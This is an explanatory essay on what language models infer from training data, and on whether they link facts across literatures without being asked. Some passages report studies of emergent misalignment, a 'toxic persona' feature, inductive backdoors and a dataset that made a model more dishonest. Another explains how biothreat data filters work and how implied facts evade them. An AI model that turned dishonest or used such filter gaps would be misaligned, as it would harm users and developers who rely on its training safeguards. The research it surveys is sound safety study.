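A model can also infer what kind of speaker would produce its training examples. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), cited in Terry's *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century bird names. The model then acted as if it came from the 19th century in other ways. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a model trained only to match numbers with places, such as 91 with "Danzig", the German name for Gdańsk. The data contained no nationalist text, but the model began to bring up German nationalism and the Nazi era unprompted.

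Patterns in such results are easy to see after the fact, so Terry stated a prediction in advance. He trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, each on just under 100 examples. He predicted that the first would become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both models' political answers changed in similar ways, with no clear lean in either direction. For instance, both supported gun rights and abortion more than the original model did.

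Each model served as a control for the other. If Terry had trained only the Southern model, its support for gun rights might have looked like evidence that it had inferred a Southern identity. He suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, or become less coherent.

In other cases there is direct evidence that a model uses an existing concept. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied GPT-4o, which can become broadly misaligned after training on incorrect advice. Fine-tuning strengthened an internal feature the paper calls "toxic persona". Activating this feature in the original GPT-4o caused similar behaviour, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced the behaviour. This fits the idea that training pushes a model towards a concept it already has.

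The push doesn't affect all prompts equally. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far each prompt's internal vector was from those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. In all twelve settings, the more distant prompts were less likely to produce misaligned answers after fine-tuning. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) also found, across five models, that the rate at which a trained trait appears on new kinds of prompt often has a regular relationship with its rate on familiar ones. The trait spread more when the researchers fine-tuned only earlier layers.

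People find these side effects hard to predict from the data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to predict which behaviour a dataset would produce. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, and a frontier language model was right in 86%. Ye and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset about business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, more dishonest. They count only dozens of earlier examples, most of which researchers had built on purpose, so nobody knows how often ordinary training data has such effects.

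### What filtering the training data can miss

Treutlein and colleagues point out that deleting every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data may not keep a model from learning it, because the remaining documents can still imply it. In their experiment, a search for sentences identifying City 50337 as Paris would have found nothing to delete.

Practical filters look for telltale words or topics. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes one that removes text related to biological threats. It first checks each pretraining document against a list of terms and keeps any document that contains no more than two of them. About 92% of the documents pass this check, and only the rest go to a classifier, which saves computation. But a document that merely hints at a fact may contain none of the terms, so the filter would keep it.

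Filters can miss explicit material too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that models can learn from short passages in otherwise harmless documents, which a filter that deletes whole documents can remove only by discarding a lot of harmless text. *DETER* (2026) notes that any relevant document its classifier misses stays in the training data. In these cases, though, the model reads the missed material directly and doesn't have to infer it.

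No one appears to have published a test of whether a large model can reconstruct a fact filtered out of its training data from scattered hints during pretraining. Treutlein and colleagues used fine-tuning data in which every document was relevant. Ordinary pretraining data contains far more irrelevant text, which could make the inference harder, although they note that the variety of pretraining data might help. The nearest evidence comes from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, in which a small transformer trained from scratch worked out entities' missing ages from comparisons alone, but its training data contained little else.

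In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety, because these would require much more complex reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which is a reason to repeat the tests on newer models. Because a model can infer facts that its training data doesn't state, a developer who wants to know whether it has a fact must test the model as well as search the data. Direct questions may not be enough. The models trained on the 70% coin answered 80%, and only a comparison with other models revealed what they had learned.

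## Whether models find links that nobody asks about

When a model trains on thousands of distances to City 50337, working out the city's location improves its predictions of all of them. With many other related facts, connecting them doesn't improve predictions this way. For example, a paper about a drug and a paper about a disease may both discuss blood, but a model can learn to predict each text without connecting them.

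### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The best-known link of this kind was one that people had missed. In 1986 Don Swanson of the University of Chicago proposed that dietary fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder that restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. According to *EpiphaNet*, he found a few reports that these patients have unusually viscous blood. He then searched for articles about blood that did not mention Raynaud's, and learned that fish oil makes blood less viscous. The two groups of articles did not cite each other. Together they contained these facts:

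- (Raynaud's syndrome, involves, high blood viscosity)
- (fish oil, lowers, blood viscosity)

Blood viscosity is the bridge entity. To get from Raynaud's to fish oil, a model would have to recall the second fact in reverse, from blood viscosity to fish oil, which models often can't do. It would also have to pick out blood viscosity from everything else it stores about the syndrome.

A clinical trial later gave the idea some support. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to take either fish oil or an olive-oil placebo. *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989) quotes their conclusion that fish oil may improve tolerance to cold. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (Wren, 2004) reports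 a search that found only five papers on the subject, three of them about text mining. One of the other two found no significant effect in patients who had Raynaud's as part of another disorder.

### Patel's question

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has asked why language models don't make discoveries like Swanson's. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* quotes a version in which he says that models have memorised almost all of human knowledge but have not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He argues that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised this much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure.

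In 2023, the post's author joked that models had probably made such connections and "we just haven't asked them", but was less sure when writing the post. Results from 2026 have since weakened Patel's premise, but in those cases people had given the model a problem to work on.

### The number of possible pairs

A prompt determines which stored facts become active. Gurnee and colleagues estimated that about 25 word-like directions are active at one position in the middle layers of Claude. Even if each were a separate concept, they would form only 300 pairs. A model that stores one million facts has far more pairs to consider:

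1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 ≈ 5 × 10¹¹

If the model wrote 1,000 tokens about each pair, checking them all would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ tokens. This is more than 30 times the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, it would cost $500 million. One million facts is a low estimate. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 23 parameters per biography, a model with 7 billion parameters could store about 300 million biographies, each with several facts.

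Asking a question makes the search much smaller. A user who asks what might treat Raynaud's has already chosen one side of the pair, which leaves about a million candidates for the other. Checking them all would take a billion tokens and cost $1,000 at $1 per million tokens. A model might therefore be able to make a connection once someone asks about the right disease, but have almost no chance of coming across it otherwise.

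#### Shared middle terms

A search can also skip pairs that have nothing in common. If each of the million facts shared an entity with 100 others, only 50 million pairs would be left. In practice, the number of shared entities varies widely. Wren analysed 12.9 million records from MEDLINE, a database of medical articles, and found that 17.5% of them mentioned "blood". Such common terms indirectly link almost any disease to almost any drug. Wren concluded that finding implied links is easy and that the hard part is judging which ones deserve attention.

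To rank the links, he first measured how much more often two terms appear in the same record than they would by chance:

MIM(A, B) = P_AB / (P_A P_B)

P_AB is the share of records that mention both terms, while P_A and P_B are the shares that mention each one. Karkada and colleagues used the logarithm of the same ratio to explain why language models place the months in a circle. For two terms A and C with t middle terms in common, Wren then calculated

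score(A, C) = (1/t) Σ_n min(MIM(A, B_n), MIM(B_n, C))

Taking the smaller value treats each inference as no stronger than its weaker step. This moved vague terms such as "females" down the list and more specific ones up. But fish oil ranked only 1,512th for Raynaud's, compared with 1,025th when Wren simply counted the middle terms.

His records ran to 2003, long after Swanson's proposal. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* repeated the search using only records from before 1986. It found 1,852 possible middle terms for Raynaud's and counted 148 as useful. Fish oil ranked 141st among the candidate treatments and other targets. Filtering out unhelpful middle terms raised it to 45th at best. A researcher could check 45 candidates for one disease, but would have to repeat this for every other disease.

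Swanson may also have had more to start from than the usual account suggests. *EpiphaNet* describes him as working outwards from Raynaud's, but Wren writes that he did not use open discovery, in which the researcher chooses only the starting term. In closed discovery, the researcher already suspects a link between two terms and looks for what connects them.

### Whether the layout of memory could help

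A model with a geometric memory might be able to search with less computation. If training moved the vectors for Raynaud's and fish oil towards the vector for blood viscosity, those two vectors would end up near each other, as A and C do in the five-entity chain. Comparing all pairs among a million entity vectors with 5,000 dimensions takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, which a modern AI chip can do in well under a minute. The model could then use its 1,000 tokens only on pairs that are close together but never appeared together in training.

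This is conjecture. The graphs that Noroozizadeh and colleagues used had only one kind of link, whereas medical knowledge has many. A substance that raises blood viscosity might be as close to Raynaud's as fish oil is, although it would probably make the condition worse. Common terms such as "blood" could also pull thousands of unrelated entities together, as they do in Wren's network. An outside program would have to make the comparisons, because an ordinary forward pass starts from a prompt and doesn't compare every pair of entities the model stores.

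### Gwern's daydreaming loop

The essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), suggests that models miss such links because they work only when someone gives them a task. People keep thinking in the background, and an idea about something they learned years ago can suddenly occur to them. To give a model something similar, Gwern proposes running a loop:

1. Pick two concepts at random from a store of facts.
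2. Have a model look for a connection that isn't obvious, for example by asking whether the concepts represent the same problem in different fields.
3. Have a critic model score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the best results to the store, where they can form new pairs, and possibly train the model on them.

Gwern offers this to illustrate what a solution might look like and doesn't claim to know how the brain does it. The essay also suggests a simpler explanation for the lack of discoveries, which is that a model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so the model can't learn from its own ideas.

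The loop takes only two concepts at a time, on the assumption that larger combinations can build up in stages. Once it has stored a useful link between A and B, it can combine that link with C. It would miss an idea that requires three concepts if no two of them look interesting together, but Gwern suspects such cases are too rare to matter much.

#### What it would cost

Going by the human example, Gwern guesses that daydreaming would cost at most 20 times as much as the model's ordinary work, but also suggests that a good version could be about 100 times as expensive, so the estimate is very rough. At 20 times, an exchange of 10,000 tokens would come with 200,000 tokens of daydreaming, enough to examine 200 pairs of facts at 1,000 tokens each. Checking every pair among a million facts once would take 2.5 billion such exchanges. No individual user could pay for that, but a company with hundreds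 of millions of users might be able to.

Gwern expects that few users would want to pay for an occasional insight. AI companies might instead run the loop themselves and train smaller, cheaper models on the results. Restricting the search to a user's own interests would save money, but it might exclude the most valuable links, which may be between concepts that seem unrelated.

#### How good the critic must be

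The loop also relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce. For example, people can laugh at a pun they couldn't have invented. But good links are so rare that even an excellent critic could approve mostly bad ones. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5 × 10¹¹ pairs contain a valuable link, and that the critic approves all of these but also one in every million worthless pairs. (These figures are invented.) It would approve 500,000 worthless pairs, so only about 0.2% of the ideas in the store would be good.

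The final check on a medical idea may be a clinical trial, which no critic model can replace. If the system stores a mistake, the loop could also combine it with other facts and produce more mistakes. Gwern recognises a version of this problem and asks whether an outside reviewer should check ideas before the system saves them.

### Which parts of a loop help

Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, built a related system and then took it apart. He gave a base model, which has only learned to continue text, the first sentence of a story and made it write 4,500 tokens with no further task. The full system watched the model's output for signs of a change in direction, called on a judge model, and sometimes restarted the text from a few saved passages. Simpler versions had only some of these parts. Afterwards, Claude Opus 5 scored short passages from 0 to 10. The averages over ten stories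 for the main model, Qwen3-30B, were:

| Version | Surprise | Connection | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain continuation | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.52 |
| Penalty for repeating words | 1.60 | 1.32 | 4.40 |
| Penalty and a new subject every 150 tokens | 3.02 | 3.68 | 6.12 |
| Full system | 2.70 | 1.85 | 6.02 |

The new subjects were short openings such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,". Adding them worked about as well as the full system, and a paragraph break without a new subject had no detectable effect. In a repeat with new stories, for which Ono Filho stated his prediction in advance, new subjects again made the text more surprising.

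Most of the gain in connection is an artefact of repetition. The system rotated through four openings, and the model often repeated what it had written the last time an opening appeared. The judge saw only the previous 600 tokens, so it could score a repeated passage as a clever return to an earlier idea. Without the repeated passages, the new subjects raised connection by 0.7 points instead of 2.4, while the gain in surprise fell only from 1.4 to 1.2.

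The parts that correspond to Gwern's critic and store did not help. In the full system, the judge never approved a passage, so Ono Filho ran a separate test with a judge that could let a promising passage continue without interruption. It did so 40 times out of 300, but the scores were no better than with interruptions at fixed intervals. Models that could see their earlier text did no better than those that had it removed. The gains also didn't accumulate over a whole story, since no version scored above 2.5 out of 10 on any measure when the judge read the full text.

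He also tried the method on a programming problem, packing items into as few bins as possible, where a computer can check each solution. Suggesting a new approach every 300 tokens increased the number of working programs from 2.0 to 9.2 per run, but the best program was no better.

These results support the part of Gwern's proposal that supplies new material, but give some reason to doubt that adding a judge and a memory is enough to turn that material into better ideas. They do not test the proposal directly. The models continued stories instead of looking for links between stored facts, the judge decided when to interrupt them instead of filtering finished ideas, and the system did not train on its best results.

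### Training on the links

Gwern's last step, training a model on new links, resembles a more modest method in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (2024). Zitong Yang and colleagues had a language model list the main entities in each document and then write about how pairs and triples of them relate. This turned 265 articles and stories, totaling 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens of new text. After training on that text, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 56% of multiple-choice questions about the documents without access to them, up from 39%. Training on the original documents alone did not help.

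So writing out the relations between entities can make a small collection of documents much easier to learn from. But the method only paired entities from the same document, which greatly reduced the number of pairs. It would write about fish oil and Raynaud's only if some document already mentioned both. Extending it to entities from different documents would bring back the problem of choosing which pairs to write about.

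In *Latent Learning* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues studied a more general form of the problem. Latent learning means picking up information that is useless for the current task but may be useful later. For example, an animal that passes an object on its way through a maze may later be able to find it. (Latent learning differs from latent composition.) The researchers argue that models that store everything in their weights are bad at latent learning, and they treat the reversal curse as an example of this failure.

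Models generalised better on many of the tests when a retrieval system put earlier experiences back into the input. The researchers made sure that this "oracle" system always retrieved something relevant. The result suggests that the information in the training data is often sufficient if it is in the input at the right moment. It doesn't show how a system could select which of a million facts to retrieve when nobody has asked a question.

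### Discoveries in 2026

Patel's claim that models had made no new connection leading to a discovery is now hard to defend, at least in mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof of a 1966 conjecture about primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The mathematicians Jared Lichtman, Terence Tao and others then developed its method into a paper that settles several related conjectures. They write that earlier work seems to have overlooked the method since a 1935 paper by Paul Erdős. Tao commented that the model's proof revealed a closer connection than anyone had made explicit between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of Markov processes, which describes random sequences of steps.

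This link between two fields appeared in a proof that someone had requested, though nobody had asked for the link itself. The request gave the model a place to look and a clear test of success. Tao said the proof had inadvertently highlighted the connection, and it was mathematicians who recognised its wider importance.

OpenAI released many more results in October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI cautioned that the others could contain errors.

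Claims outside mathematics are harder to assess. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have had important facts in its input and not needed to find them in its weights.

#### When someone supplies both papers

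In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) divide discovery into two steps, choosing which earlier papers to combine and working out what follows from them, and deliberately test models only on the second. Each of their about 17,000 examples contains summaries of two papers and the main idea of a later paper that built on both. A model sees the summaries and has to predict the idea. A judge model then scores the prediction's similarity to the actual idea from 1 to 10.

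Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 4.75, meaning its ideas were usually on the right topic but missed the main contribution. Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same. After the researchers trained the small model to produce ideas closer to the real ones, it scored about 34% higher than Gemini 3 Pro, even when neither earlier paper had appeared in its training examples.

Combining two papers is therefore difficult even when a model doesn't have to search for them. The test also provides unusually helpful papers, because another model picked them after reading the later paper. The scores may be somewhat too high, because the test papers date from after July 2023 and the models, which were pretrained later than that, may already have seen some of them.

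#### Written reasoning as a search

When a model works on a proof, it can write down an idea, test it and try another. Its writing can activate facts that were not active when it first read the question. A run of 100,000 tokens is long enough to examine 100 pairs of ideas at 1,000 tokens each. With search tools, the model can also find facts that it doesn't store. Success under these conditions shows that the whole process can find a new link, but not that the model noticed the link in one forward pass or would have looked for it without a problem to solve.

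Researchers could test for unprompted linking by training a model on two facts that share a middle term and never appear in the same document. They could then ask an open question about the first subject, such as what is interesting about a certain disease, and have the model answer immediately. If it mentioned the drug linked to that disease more often than a copy trained without one of the two facts, it would have found the link without being asked about it. The experiments on the two-hop curse suggest that models would find this difficult with newly taught facts, since they usually fail to combine two of them even when the question spells out the chain.
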